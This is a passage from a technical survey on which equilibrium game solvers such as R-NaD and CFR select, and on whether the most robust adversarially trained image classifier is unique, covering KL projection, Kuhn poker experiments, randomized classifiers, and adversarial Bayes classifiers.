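$$\mathrm{KL}(x_\tau\|\rho)+\mathrm{KL}(y_\tau\|\sigma)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(x^*\|\rho)+\mathrm{KL}(y^*\|\sigma).$$

So at every penalty strength, the solution is at least as close to the references as any equilibrium. As τ approaches zero, the penalty can offset only smaller and smaller gains from deviating, so the solution approaches the equilibrium set. Its limit is an equilibrium at least as close to the references as any other. Because equilibria are interchangeable, each player's distance can be minimized separately. The defender's limit is therefore the minimax strategy with the smallest KL divergence from ρ, called the KL projection of ρ onto the optimal set. This argument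 assumes that the references give every action positive probability.

Every mixture in the D1/D2 game is minimax, so projection leaves any reference unchanged, whether it is (0.5, 0.5) or (0.9, 0.1), and the reference alone determines the outcome. At *c* = ¼, the payoffs also constrain the outcome, and a reference of (0.9, 0.1) leads to (0.75, 0.25), the closest minimax strategy.

Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, studies the same question for a single optimizer and shows that the penalized solution approaches the set of optimal solutions exponentially fast in 1/τ, but only once τ is small compared with the gap between the best corner and the next best. Near-ties make that gap small. In the −0.99 game, D1 still has probability 0.27 at τ = 0.01 and becomes negligible only around τ = 0.001.

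A uniform reference leads to the minimax strategy with the highest entropy, but which strategy that is depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the list contains D1 twice under different names, a uniform reference puts two-thirds of its probability on D1, and so does the resulting defender. Maximum entropy also differs from Dresher's criterion, which selects the minimax strategy that gains the most from the attacker's least damaging mistake. In Kuhn poker, the probability of bluffing with a jack is 0.201 under maximum entropy and 1/6 under Dresher's criterion.

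### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, introduced a simple way to solve the penalized game. In magnetic mirror descent, each player computes the expected payoff *q*ₜ of each of its actions against the opponent's current policy. It then chooses the next policy π to maximize

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[q_t(a)]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\rho)-\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t).$$

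The first penalty pulls the policy towards the reference, which Sokota and colleagues call the magnet. The second keeps it near the current policy πₜ, and the step size η controls how far it can move. The maximum has a closed form:

$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\big(\pi_t\,\rho^{\tau\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t}\big)^{1/(1+\tau\eta)}.$$

Without the magnet (τ = 0), this is multiplicative weights.

When the attacker plays only a1, the payoff term is the same for D1 and D2 and cancels. Each step then divides the gap between the policy's log-odds and the reference's by 1 + τη. With τη = 0.1 and a uniform reference, a defender that starts at 0.9 reaches 0.70 after ten steps and 0.505 after fifty. Under plain gradient play, it would stay at 0.9. The magnet therefore gradually removes the effect of the starting point and of any early mistakes by the attacker.

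Sokota and colleagues prove that the policies converge to the penalized solution if the step size η is at most τ/*L*², where τ is the penalty strength and *L* is the largest payoff in absolute value. Their KL distance from that solution then shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + τη per step. At the largest step size allowed, training with a penalty ten times weaker takes about a hundred times as many steps.

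For a fixed τ, the end point is generally not a minimax strategy of the original game. Sokota and colleagues tried two remedies, weakening the penalty during training and letting the magnet trail behind the current policy. Both lowered exploitability in four small benchmark games and did about as well as CFR or better, though CFR+ did best overall. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that no convergence proof is known for either remedy.

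### Regularized Nash dynamics

Regularized Nash dynamics, or R-NaD, moves the reference in stages. It is the learning method behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego that Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. The method repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards. When a player takes action *a*, subtract η log(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)) from its reward and add the same amount to its opponent's, where η is now the penalty strength. On average, this charges each player a KL penalty and keeps the game zero-sum.
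2. Let both players learn in the modified game until their policies stop changing. Perolat and colleagues use replicator dynamics, the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights. The penalty gives the game a single fixed point, and the KL divergence from it to the current policies keeps falling.
3. Make the fixed point the new reference, and start again.

If the fixed point equals the reference, the penalty is zero there and has no effect on the policies, so they form an equilibrium of the original game. Perolat and colleagues cite a proof that the sequence of fixed points converges to an equilibrium. In their matching pennies example, both players start with a reference that plays heads with probability 0.999, and the penalty strength is 0.2. The first stage ends with heads probabilities of 0.896 and 0.263. Solving the same equations with these as references gives about 0.47 and 0.39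 for the second stage, which are closer to the equilibrium of 0.5 each.

*NashPG* (2025) uses the same idea in a policy-gradient method. Each stage's penalized game has only one solution, and the reference determines it. The penalty strength can stay fixed because updating the reference gradually removes the penalty's effect.

### Comparing solvers on known equilibrium sets

The projection argument covers a fixed reference and a vanishing penalty, but R-NaD uses a moving reference and a fixed penalty. In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal tested where R-NaD and other solvers end up in five matrix games and Kuhn poker, whose equilibrium sets he could calculate exactly. All solvers started from uniform policies and used exact payoffs, so repeated runs gave identical results.

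The table gives the probability of one chosen action in four of the games. In Kuhn poker, the action is bluffing with a jack.

| Game | Maximum entropy | R-NaD | CFR | CFR+ | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies with a safe action | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| Asymmetric game with a safe action | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.293 | 0.275 | 0.332 |
| Game with a two-dimensional equilibrium set | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.264 | 0.246 | 0.332 |
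| Kuhn poker | 0.201 | 0.180 | did not converge | 0.068 | 0.203 |

In the three games with symmetric equilibrium sets, CFR, CFR+ and R-NaD agreed almost exactly. In the asymmetric games, R-NaD stayed at or near the maximum-entropy equilibrium, while CFR and CFR+ moved away from it. The two-dimensional game is a stricter test because a method has to match two numbers at once. The exact maximum-entropy equilibrium in that game is (0.161, 0.256). R-NaD reached (0.162, 0.257), and CFR+ reached (0.246, 0.135).

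More iterations did not close the gap. In the asymmetric game with a safe action, the CFR+ result moved from 0.272 after 2,000 iterations to 0.283 after 200,000, further from 0.218, even though its exploitability kept falling.

Leal then generated 180 random games. Each has a two-by-two core with a unique mixed equilibrium, plus one to three safe actions that yield the core's value whatever the opponent does. In the 162 games where both methods converged, R-NaD reached the maximum-entropy strategy every time, with a median error of 0.0002. CFR+ reached a lower-entropy strategy in 94% of them. R-NaD failed to converge in about half of the games unless Leal scaled its step size to each game's payoffs.

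The equilibrium selected also depended on the reference. In Kuhn poker, Leal tilted R-NaD's initial reference towards or away from betting. R-NaD reached an exact equilibrium in every case, but the bluffing probability ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. The result moved in the same direction as the KL projection for moderate tilts but not for extreme ones, where the projection is only a rough guide.

CFR's drift has no accepted explanation. A common one is that the drift comes from the rule that gives actions with negative regret no probability, since this favours strategies that use few actions. The rule is not the cause, however, because the drift remained when Leal replaced it with a softmax, which gives every action some probability, and left the rest of CFR unchanged. In the asymmetric game with a safe action, the result moved from 0.293 to 0.334, further from 0.218.

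These results show that a game with many equilibria can still produce a predictable defender. The algorithm selects the same equilibrium on every run, even though the payoffs allow several. Someone who knows the algorithm and its reference can often predict the result without running it.

### How far the projection rule extends

Leal conjectures that R-NaD always ends at the KL projection of its first reference. For the random games, a short argument explains why it does. The opponent has two actions and uses both in equilibrium, so any two minimax strategies *x* and *x*′ earn the same against each of them. Take logarithms in the update for magnetic mirror descent and look at the quantity

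$$\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\log \pi_i .$$

The payoff term drops out, so the payoffs cannot change this quantity. If training starts at the reference, the quantity never changes, even when the reference moves to the current policy. The only minimax strategy that preserves it for every pair *x*, *x*′ is the KL projection of the first reference.

The argument fails if the attacker can make mistakes, because these can move the defender along its optimal set before they disappear. For example, when R-NaD runs on the D1/D2 game with a penalty of 0.5, a defender reference of (0.9, 0.1) and a uniform attacker reference, the first stage ends with the defender playing D1 with probability 0.886. Later stages start from there instead of from 0.9, and the defender settles at 0.883. So the conjecture does not hold exactly for every game and reference, although the error is negligible at a penalty of 0.1.

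Kuhn poker also has such mistakes, and it is the only one of the six games where R-NaD missed maximum entropy by a visible margin. Leal attributes the miss to a very flat peak in entropy, since the strategy R-NaD reached has 99.7% of the maximum. His follow-up paper, *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026), reports that the gap shrinks towards zero as the penalty weakens, as expected under both explanations.

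Leal's two Kuhn poker strategies, which came from R-NaD and CFR+, differed by up to 0.0181 in their payoffs against flawed opponents. In the matrix games, the two methods differed by only 0.0032 to 0.0078. The opponent has no mistakes to make in the games with safe actions, so exact minimax strategies would have tied there, and the differences probably arose because CFR+ stopped slightly short of equilibrium. Kuhn poker is therefore the only real evidence here on how much selection matters, and its small stakes are a poor guide to other games, such as the D1/D2 game, where the difference can be a full point.

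### Evidence from neural networks

A solver can adjust each decision separately when it uses a table of probabilities. A neural network shares parameters across decisions, so an update in one situation changes its behaviour in others, which could override the effect of the reference.

In a follow-up, Leal tested this on a very small scale by training networks with 490 to 787 parameters to play Kuhn poker. He used R-NaD with nine different references, each an equilibrium strategy. A simple feed-forward network ended within 0.03 of the table-based solver for every reference. A network with attention, the mechanism that language models use, differed from the other two by up to 0.043. When Leal matched the two networks in size and step size, he found no significant average difference, but the attention network's results varied 1.6 times as much between random seeds.

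Leal also used a table-based policy to separate the effect of the reference from that of the starting point. A policy that started at a bluffing probability of 0.05 with a reference at 0.30 ended at 0.300. When Leal swapped the two numbers, it ended at 0.050. Across the five games with one-dimensional equilibrium sets, setting the reference to a chosen equilibrium produced that equilibrium with an average error of 0.007.

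The method also failed in two ways that a developer who measured only exploitability would miss. With too large a step size, runs on matching pennies with a safe action ended close to equilibrium, with a median exploitability of 0.0007, but they were scattered along the equilibrium set with a standard deviation of about 0.10. A smaller step removed the scatter. In the asymmetric game with a safe action, a reference of 0.32 led to a result of about 0.186 even with the smaller step, although exploitability was below 10⁻⁸.

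A fixed reference that isn't itself an equilibrium leaves the policy exploitable. Leal found an exploitability of 0.08 to 0.25 with such references, more than the size of Kuhn poker's value. Updating the reference during training avoids most of this exploitability. A developer who wants a particular equilibrium therefore has to know roughly what it looks like beforehand, which is realistic for Kuhn poker but rarely for a large game.

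All these experiments used exact payoffs in games with at most 12 decision points, and only the Kuhn poker runs used neural networks. Large-scale results show that regularized self-play can train strong networks, but not which equilibrium they reach. Sokota and colleagues trained networks on two board games with hidden information, and a trained opponent exploited them less than it exploited two standard baselines. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players and placed third on the largest online Stratego platform. Nobody can compute Stratego's equilibrium set, so nobody knows whether DeepNash is near the equilibrium predicted from its reference.

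## Image classifiers: is the most robust classifier unique?

Nobody can compute the full set of most robust classifiers for real photographs, or the full set of equilibria for Stratego. But when each input is a single number, we can often work out the minimax classifiers exactly and compare how they classify ordinary data.

### The perturbation game

Suppose there are two classes, positive and negative. The defender chooses a set *A* of inputs to label positive and labels everything else negative. The attacker sees *A* and may move each input *x* by a distance of at most ε. It fools the classifier on a positive input if it can reach any point outside *A*, and on a negative input if it can reach any point inside *A*. The attacker's payoff is the share of inputs on which it succeeds, called the adversarial risk:

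$$R^{\varepsilon}(A)=\Pr\big(y=+1,\;B_\varepsilon(x)\not\subset A\big)+\Pr\big(y=-1,\;B_\varepsilon(x)\cap A\neq\emptyset\big),$$

where *B*ε(*x*) is the set of points within ε of *x*. This payoff counts mistakes, whereas actual training uses a smoother loss such as cross-entropy.

With ε = 0, the formula gives the clean error, the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. This is the defender's loss against an attacker who never alters an input. That strategy is usually suboptimal for the attacker, so minimax classifiers with the same adversarial risk can have different clean errors.

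### How a small cost removes the equilibrium

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that a version of this game has no equilibrium between a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attacker. Besides having the budget ε, their attacker pays a penalty of λ times the share of inputs it moves, with λ between 0 and 1. The argument has three steps:

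1. Moving an input is worth the cost only if it changes a correct label to a wrong one. The attacker therefore moves every correctly labelled input that it can push across the boundary, and leaves the rest alone.
2. Consider the strip of the positive region that lies within ε of the boundary. The attacker has moved all the positives out of it. Any negatives there stay, because the classifier already mislabels them.
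3. The strip now contains only negatives, so the defender's best response is to relabel it as negative.

Therefore, no classifier is a best response to the best attack on it. Pinot and colleagues prove the same result when the attacker is penalized for the average distance it moves the inputs.

Without a penalty, an equilibrium can exist. Suppose the two classes form bell curves of equal width and height, with the decision boundary halfway between their centres. An attacker who can move each input by at most a small distance ε moves every input that far towards the other class. The halfway boundary is still the best one for the shifted data, and no other attack causes more errors. Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium trivial, because the attacker has to alter inputs even where that achieves nothing. The equilibrium attack in Balcan and colleagues' linear game was fragile in a similar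 way, since the attacker had no incentive to keep to it.

The missing equilibrium matters little if λ is small. The penalty on the share of inputs moved never exceeds λ. In the bell-curve example, the attacker can therefore gain at most λ by deviating from the trivial equilibrium, and the defender can gain nothing, so the pair of strategies is still an approximate equilibrium.

Pinot and colleagues also proved that a randomized classifier can beat any deterministic one in their penalized game. They mix the original classifier with a best response to the attack on it, so that an attack that fools one often fails against the other. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their mixture classified 55% of images correctly under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On unattacked images, the mixture's accuracy was 80% and the single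 network's was 83%. These robustness figures may be too high, because Dbouk and Shanbhag report in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that later work found existing mixtures of this kind more vulnerable than their designers had claimed.

### Randomizing when the choice of classifiers is limited

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) drops the penalty and lets both players randomize. In its example, half the data are negatives at 0, and the other half are positives split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers: *f*₁ labels an input positive if it is below −½, and *f*₂ labels it positive if it is above ½.

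Each classifier has a clean error of 25% and an adversarial risk of 100%. If the defender picks one of them at random for each input, the attacker must guess whether to move a negative to −1, which fools *f*₁, or to +1, which fools *f*₂. The attacker succeeds half the time on negatives and always on positives, so the risk falls to 75%. The attacker must randomize too, because if it always moved negatives to +1, the defender could switch to *f*₁ and reduce the risk to 50%.

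Meunier and colleagues prove that a defender who can randomize over any given family of classifiers loses nothing by moving first, provided the loss is bounded and satisfies a mild continuity condition. Under these conditions, an approximate equilibrium always exists, and an exact one exists if the family is finite.

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly when mixing helps. For each input, the matching penny gap is the share of the mixture that the attacker could fool with separate perturbations, minus the largest share that it could fool with a single perturbation. The risk of the mixture equals the average risk of its members minus the average gap. In the example above, the gap is ½ for negatives and 0 for positives, because moving a positive to 0 fools both classifiers. The average gap is therefore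 ¼, which explains the fall in risk from 100% to 75%. In another of the paper's examples, no linear classifier has a risk below 1/3, but an equal mixture of two linear classifiers has a risk of 1/4.

### When one classifier is enough

These gains depend on limiting which classifiers the defender can choose. In Meunier and colleagues' example, a classifier that labels everything positive has a risk of 50%, lower than the mixture's.

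Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that when there are two classes, for any randomized classifier, some deterministic one does at least as well. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that the randomized classifier labels *x* positive. For each threshold *t* between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that labels *x* positive when *h*(*x*) exceeds *t*. For a positive input, the attacker does best by moving to the reachable point where *h* is lowest, whatever the threshold. The matching penny gap between these classifiers is therefore zero, and their average risk equals that of the randomized classifier, so at least one of them must do as well as the randomized classifier.

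The better classifier may lie outside the family that the defender started with. In the example, thresholding produces two classifiers, neither of which is *f*₁ or *f*₂. With a threshold below ½, the classifier labels everything beyond ±½ positive and has a risk of 100%, while with a threshold of ½ or more, it labels everything negative and has a risk of 50%.

In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) prove that an equilibrium with a deterministic classifier exists if the defender can choose practically any region of ordinary space as *A*. The attacker can still randomize in effect by sending identical inputs to different places. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) proves a similar theorem without assuming, as the first such result did, that the data have a probability density.

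With more than two classes, a single threshold no longer describes the defender's choices. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) construct distributions for which randomizing the classifier significantly lowers the best achievable risk.

The results look contradictory until one compares their assumptions:

| Result | Attacker | Defender's choices | Equilibrium |
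|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | Budget ε plus a penalty for moving inputs | One classifier with a continuous score, two classes | None |
| Meunier and colleagues | Budget ε | Any mixture over a given family | Approximate, and exact if the family is finite |
| Pydi and Jog | Budget ε | One classifier with almost any decision region, two classes | Exact |

Image classifiers usually have more than two classes, and a network architecture can represent only some decision regions, so a developer can't assume that a single network is as good as a mixture. But mixtures have drawbacks. Meunier and colleagues used them to improve robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a little over one percentage point, but training two models took about four times as long as standard adversarial training. A mixture's guarantee is also an average over its random choices, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that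 repeated attempts make an attacker's task easier. If each attempt has an independent 25% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 94% of the time.

### The adversarial Bayes classifier

In ordinary classification, the Bayes classifier is the one with the lowest possible error. It labels each input with its more probable class, so it is unique except on inputs where the classes are equally probable. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, asks when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique. This is a set *A* with the lowest possible adversarial risk, so it is a minimax strategy among deterministic classifiers.

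Two classifiers that disagree with probability zero are ordinarily considered equivalent, but their errors under attack can differ. Suppose one classifier labels every number above 0 positive, and a second does the same except that it labels 5 negative. If the data have a probability density, an input is exactly 5 with probability zero, so the two have the same clean error. But an attacker can move every positive input between 5 − ε and 5 + ε to 5, which the second classifier labels negative.

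Frank therefore calls two adversarial Bayes classifiers equivalent up to degeneracy if every set that contains their intersection and lies inside their union is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. The defender can then label the inputs where the two disagree in any pattern without raising the adversarial risk. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if every two adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

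For data with a probability density, Frank shows that the most robust classifier is unique exactly when some optimal attack leaves almost no inputs at points where the two classes are equally likely. If every optimal attack creates such ties on a noticeable share of the data, different optimal classifiers can break them differently. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) uses the same test for uniqueness.

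### Two Gaussians

Suppose positives and negatives are equally common and follow normal distributions with means 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The Bayes classifier labels an input positive if it is above 0, and its clean error is 15.9%.

Under attack, this classifier loses every positive below ε and every negative above −ε. Its adversarial risk is Φ(ε − 1), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function:

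| Budget ε | Threshold at 0 | Always positive | Always negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 46.0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 50% | 50% |

When ε is below 1, the attacker can shift the positives down by ε and the negatives up by ε. The threshold at 0 is still the best classifier for the shifted data, and its error is Φ(ε − 1), so the attacker guarantees at least that much error. The defender guarantees no more than that by using the threshold at 0, so both strategies are minimax. When ε is 1 or more, the attacker can shift each class by exactly 1, which makes the two distributions coincide, and every classifier is then wrong half the time. The two constant classifiers keep the error at 50% against any attack.

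Frank proves that, for any two means and a shared variance, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means. For larger ε, "always positive" and "always negative" are both optimal, although they disagree on every input. They are not equivalent up to degeneracy, because the classifier with its threshold at 0 lies between them and has a higher risk.

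No one would deploy either constant classifier, so this example alone gives developers little reason to worry. Uniqueness fails only when the attacker is strong enough to make the classes indistinguishable and the classes are equally common. If positives were more common, "always positive" would have the lower risk.

### Equally robust classifiers with different clean accuracy

Frank's other examples are more troubling, because in them the choice among equally robust classifiers affects accuracy on ordinary data.

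In one example, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. An input above 0 is positive with probability ¾, and an input at or below 0 is negative with probability ¾. Suppose the classifier labels everything above a threshold *y* positive. Raising *y* slightly exposes positives near *y* + ε to attack but protects negatives near *y* − ε. If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the densities of positives and negatives, the threshold can be optimal only where these effects balance:

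$$p_1(y+\varepsilon)=p_0(y-\varepsilon).$$

Here both densities equal 3/8 for every *y* strictly between −ε and ε. Frank shows that all thresholds from −ε to ε are optimal when ε is at most 1/3. At ε = 0.2 they all have an adversarial risk of 40%, but the clean error is 25% for a threshold at 0 and 30% for a threshold at −0.2 or 0.2. At ε = 1/3 the two constant classifiers are also optimal. Every optimal classifier then has an adversarial risk of 50%, while the clean errors range from 25% to 50%. In this example, more than one classifier is optimal at every positive ε, even though the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique.

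In another example, the optimal classifier is unique except at one perturbation budget, ε. Inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the density of negatives is (1 + *x*)/6 and that of positives is (1 − *x*)/3, so two-thirds of the data are positive. For budgets below about 0.225, the optimal classifier labels inputs positive below a threshold of (1 + ε)/3. For larger budgets, it labels everything positive. At the budget where the optimum switches, both classifiers have an adversarial risk of 33.3%, but the threshold classifier has a clean error of 22.4%, while the one that labels everything positive has a clean error of 33.3%.

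Near the crossover, uniqueness is of little practical help, even though the exact tie occurs at only one value of ε. At ε = 0.23, "always positive" is the only optimal classifier up to degeneracy, with an adversarial risk of 33.3% compared with the threshold's 33.6%. Choosing the threshold instead would raise adversarial risk by 0.3 percentage points but lower clean error by 11 points. The near-tied D1/D2 game has the same problem.

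Uniqueness up to degeneracy doesn't determine clean accuracy either. Suppose the negatives, 10% of the data, are spread evenly between −¼ and ¼, and the positives evenly over the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. At ε = 1/8, a classifier that labels everything positive has a clean error of 10% and an adversarial risk of 10%. A second classifier labels the inputs between −1/8 and 1/8 negative. It gets half of the negatives right, so its clean error is 5%. Its adversarial risk is still 10%, because the attacker can push practically all of those negatives out of the interval but can't push any positives into it.

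These two classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy, and Frank shows that the optimum is unique in that sense at every ε. The definition treats the disagreement as irrelevant because a strong attacker makes it irrelevant, but users who submit ordinary inputs would see twice as many mistakes from one classifier as from the other. (Frank's text gives a larger difference in clean error, 2(1 − 4ε)/5, but the stated densities imply (1 − 4ε)/10.)

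Frank concludes that choosing carefully among adversarial Bayes classifiers could reduce the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. A developer would first minimize the adversarial risk, then choose the minimizer with the lowest clean error. Like Dresher's procedure, this keeps the worst-case guarantee, but it optimizes against only one mistake, the adversary's failure to attack.

These examples all have one-dimensional inputs. In one dimension, if the data have a density, every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent up to degeneracy to one whose boundary points are more than 2ε apart, so one can list the candidates and compare their risks. Frank describes the higher-dimensional problem as open. The examples therefore prove that equally robust classifiers can differ in accuracy, but they don't show how often this happens with images.

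### When minimizing a convex loss works

Training algorithms can't directly minimize the number of mistakes, because that number changes in jumps. Instead, the network produces a score *s*, whose sign is the predicted label, and training minimizes a loss φ(*ys*), where *y* is the true label, +1 or −1. Common choices for φ, such as the logistic loss, are convex. In ordinary classification, most convex losses are consistent, which means that whenever the average loss of a sequence of score functions approaches its minimum, the error does too.

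That can fail when an attacker perturbs the data. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, recounts an earlier proof that no convex loss is consistent under attack for every distribution. The paper then shows that if the data have a probability density, and the loss φ is convex, continuous, non-increasing and tends to zero for large scores, minimizing the adversarial loss reliably minimizes the adversarial risk if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

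The Gaussian example with ε = 1.5 shows what goes wrong without uniqueness:

1. The attacker can make the two classes identical. Any score *s* then has an average loss of ½φ(*s*) + ½φ(−*s*), which is at least φ(0) because φ is convex. No score function can have a worst-case loss below φ(0).
2. Take a classifier that scores inputs above 0 as 1/*n* and the rest as −1/*n*. Whatever the attacker does, the loss is at most φ(−1/*n*), which approaches φ(0) as *n* grows.
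3. The loss therefore approaches its minimum. But the signs of the scores never change, so this is always the threshold at 0, with an adversarial risk of 69.1% instead of the optimal 50%.

The loss does not favor a constant label, because scores near zero give almost the same loss whether they are positive or negative. When the optimum is unique, some optimal attack leaves almost no inputs evenly split between the classes, so scores near zero give too high a loss to be part of a minimum.

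Frank also proves consistency, without assuming a density, when the best possible adversarial risk is zero. This covers classes that are more than 2ε apart, provided the loss is consistent in ordinary classification.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a sequence of score functions whose loss approaches the minimum, and it guarantees only the adversarial risk. In the example where clean error could be 5% or 10%, the optimum is unique up to degeneracy, so training with a convex loss would reach the optimal adversarial risk of 10%, but the theorem doesn't determine the clean error.

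### Finite data and implicit bias

A real training set contains finitely many images, which leaves much more freedom. If images with different labels are always more than 2ε apart, many different networks of sufficient size can label every training image correctly under every allowed perturbation. These networks must agree within ε of each training image, but they can disagree elsewhere, including on new images.

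A linear classifier with two weights shows how training leads to one such solution. Suppose the training set contains one positive example, (2, 1), and one negative example, (−2, −1), and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5. The classifier predicts the sign of *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. It withstands every allowed attack whether it relies on the first feature alone, the second alone, or any positive combination of the two. In each case, scaling up the weights drives the logistic loss towards zero.

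Once both weights are positive, the worst attack moves the positive example to (1.5, 0.5) and the negative one to (−1.5, −0.5). Each gradient step therefore adds a multiple of (1.5, 0.5) to the weights. The total added grows without limit, so the starting weights eventually become negligible by comparison, and the ratio of the first weight to the second approaches 3 to 1. Among weight vectors of a given length, the one with this ratio keeps the attacked examples farthest from the boundary on the correct side.

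Other ratios also bring the loss as close to zero as one likes, so the preference for that ratio comes from the algorithm. Researchers call this preference implicit bias, and it depends on the update rule. If each step changed both weights by the same fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss, the ratio would approach 1 to 1. Both classifiers are perfectly robust on the training data, but they label the input (1, −2) differently. The first gives it a score proportional to 3 − 2, which is positive, and the second gives it a score proportional to 1 − 2, which is negative.

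The starting weights stop mattering in this example because the loss is convex and training continues forever. In a deep network, different random starting points can lead to different solutions, even with the same data and update rule.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can also continue for too long and cause robust overfitting, in which a network's accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while its accuracy on attacked test images falls.

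A mislabelled training image shows how robust overfitting could happen. An ordinary network can fit the image by giving the wrong label at a single point. An adversarially trained network must give the wrong label everywhere within ε of the image, so an attacker can push any test image within 2ε of it into that region. Robust overfitting in practice may also have other causes.

The usual remedy for overfitting is to stop training early. On CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues tested their models against a PGD attack after every pass through the data and kept the most robust version. Mixtures of several models seemed to overfit less, but Meunier and colleagues caution that the experiments required too much computation to support precise conclusions.

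Early stopping makes it less useful to ask which equilibrium training reaches. The developer stops before solving the game on the training set, because a classifier closer to that solution can be less robust on new images. The final classifier therefore depends on when training stops, as well as on the update rule and the starting weights.

### How much trained classifiers differ

Jones and colleagues suggested in 2022 that robustness might remove most of this freedom. They found that adversarially trained image classifiers had similar internal representations even when their architectures differed, and proposed that training one robust model amounts to training them all.

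*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested whether such models also make the same predictions. It compared pairs of models trained with the same perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 or on one of two versions of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. On ordinary images, the models agreed less often as the budget increased.

Part of this decline could come from lower accuracy, since robust models make more mistakes on clean images and those mistakes can differ between models. But Klabunde and colleagues found much less agreement among highly robust models than the differences in their accuracy would allow. When they replaced the final layer of the most robust ImageNet models with a newly trained one, the models became less accurate but agreed with each other more. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to arise in the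 final layer, which turns the internal representation into a label.

More robust models did agree more often on one kind of image. Klabunde and colleagues altered a picture from one class until a model's internal representation of it nearly matched that of a picture from another class. The altered image contains mainly the features that the model uses, so the greater agreement suggests that more robust models rely on more similar features, even though they agree less often on ordinary photographs.

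These comparisons include models with different architectures, so they don't isolate the effect of chance. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) varied each source of randomness in training separately. Among models with similar accuracy, random starting weights caused most of the disagreement, and the share of test inputs that received conflicting labels reached about 50% in some settings. The paper did not test whether adversarial training increases or reduces this effect.

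Meunier and colleagues ran each experiment twice and reported the better result because training might be unstable, which hints that chance matters in adversarial training too. A proper test would be to adversarially train one architecture many times, changing only the random seed, and compare how the resulting classifiers label clean and attacked images. Such published results are hard to find, so there is no good estimate of how often two equally robust classifiers trained this way would label the same photograph differently.

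## When attacker and defender do not have opposite payoffs

In the perturbation game, the attacker gains exactly what the classifier loses. Many real opponents have other aims. A spammer wants to reach customers and gains nothing when a filter blocks a wedding invitation, but the email provider does lose. Game theorists call games whose payoffs need not be opposite general-sum. Having several equilibria in such a game can remove the defender's guarantee as well as leave its behaviour undetermined.

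### Mixing parts of two equilibria

Suppose an email provider can set its filter to accept newsletters in format A or in format B, and a publisher has to pick a format without knowing the setting. Both want the newsletter to arrive, but A is cheaper for the provider and B suits the publisher. Each cell gives the provider's payoff first:

| | Publisher uses A | Publisher uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Provider accepts A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
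| Provider accepts B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The game has three equilibria. Both players choose A in the first, and both choose B in the second. In the third, the provider accepts A with probability 2/3, the publisher uses A with probability 1/3, and each earns 2/3 on average. The provider's payoff is therefore 2, 1 or 2/3 depending on the equilibrium, so the game has no single value.

Interchangeability also fails. If the provider uses its strategy from the first equilibrium and the publisher uses its strategy from the second, the filter blocks the newsletter and both earn 0, less than in any of the three equilibria. If a blocked newsletter reduced each player's payoff by 1,000, the first two equilibria would still exist and the mismatch would be far worse. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, point out that players who aim at different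 equilibria can do arbitrarily badly.

An equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees the equilibrium payoff either. A provider that always accepts A expects 2 but could get 0. Its safest strategy, accepting A with probability 1/3, has an expected payoff of 2/3 whatever the publisher does, but it is not part of any equilibrium.

### The training loss

Adversarial training can be non-zero-sum even if the attacker's only aim is to cause errors. Training replaces the number of errors with a smooth loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues that this replacement suits the defender but not the attacker. Up to a constant factor, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so the defender limits the error by lowering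 it, but the attacker can raise it without causing any error.

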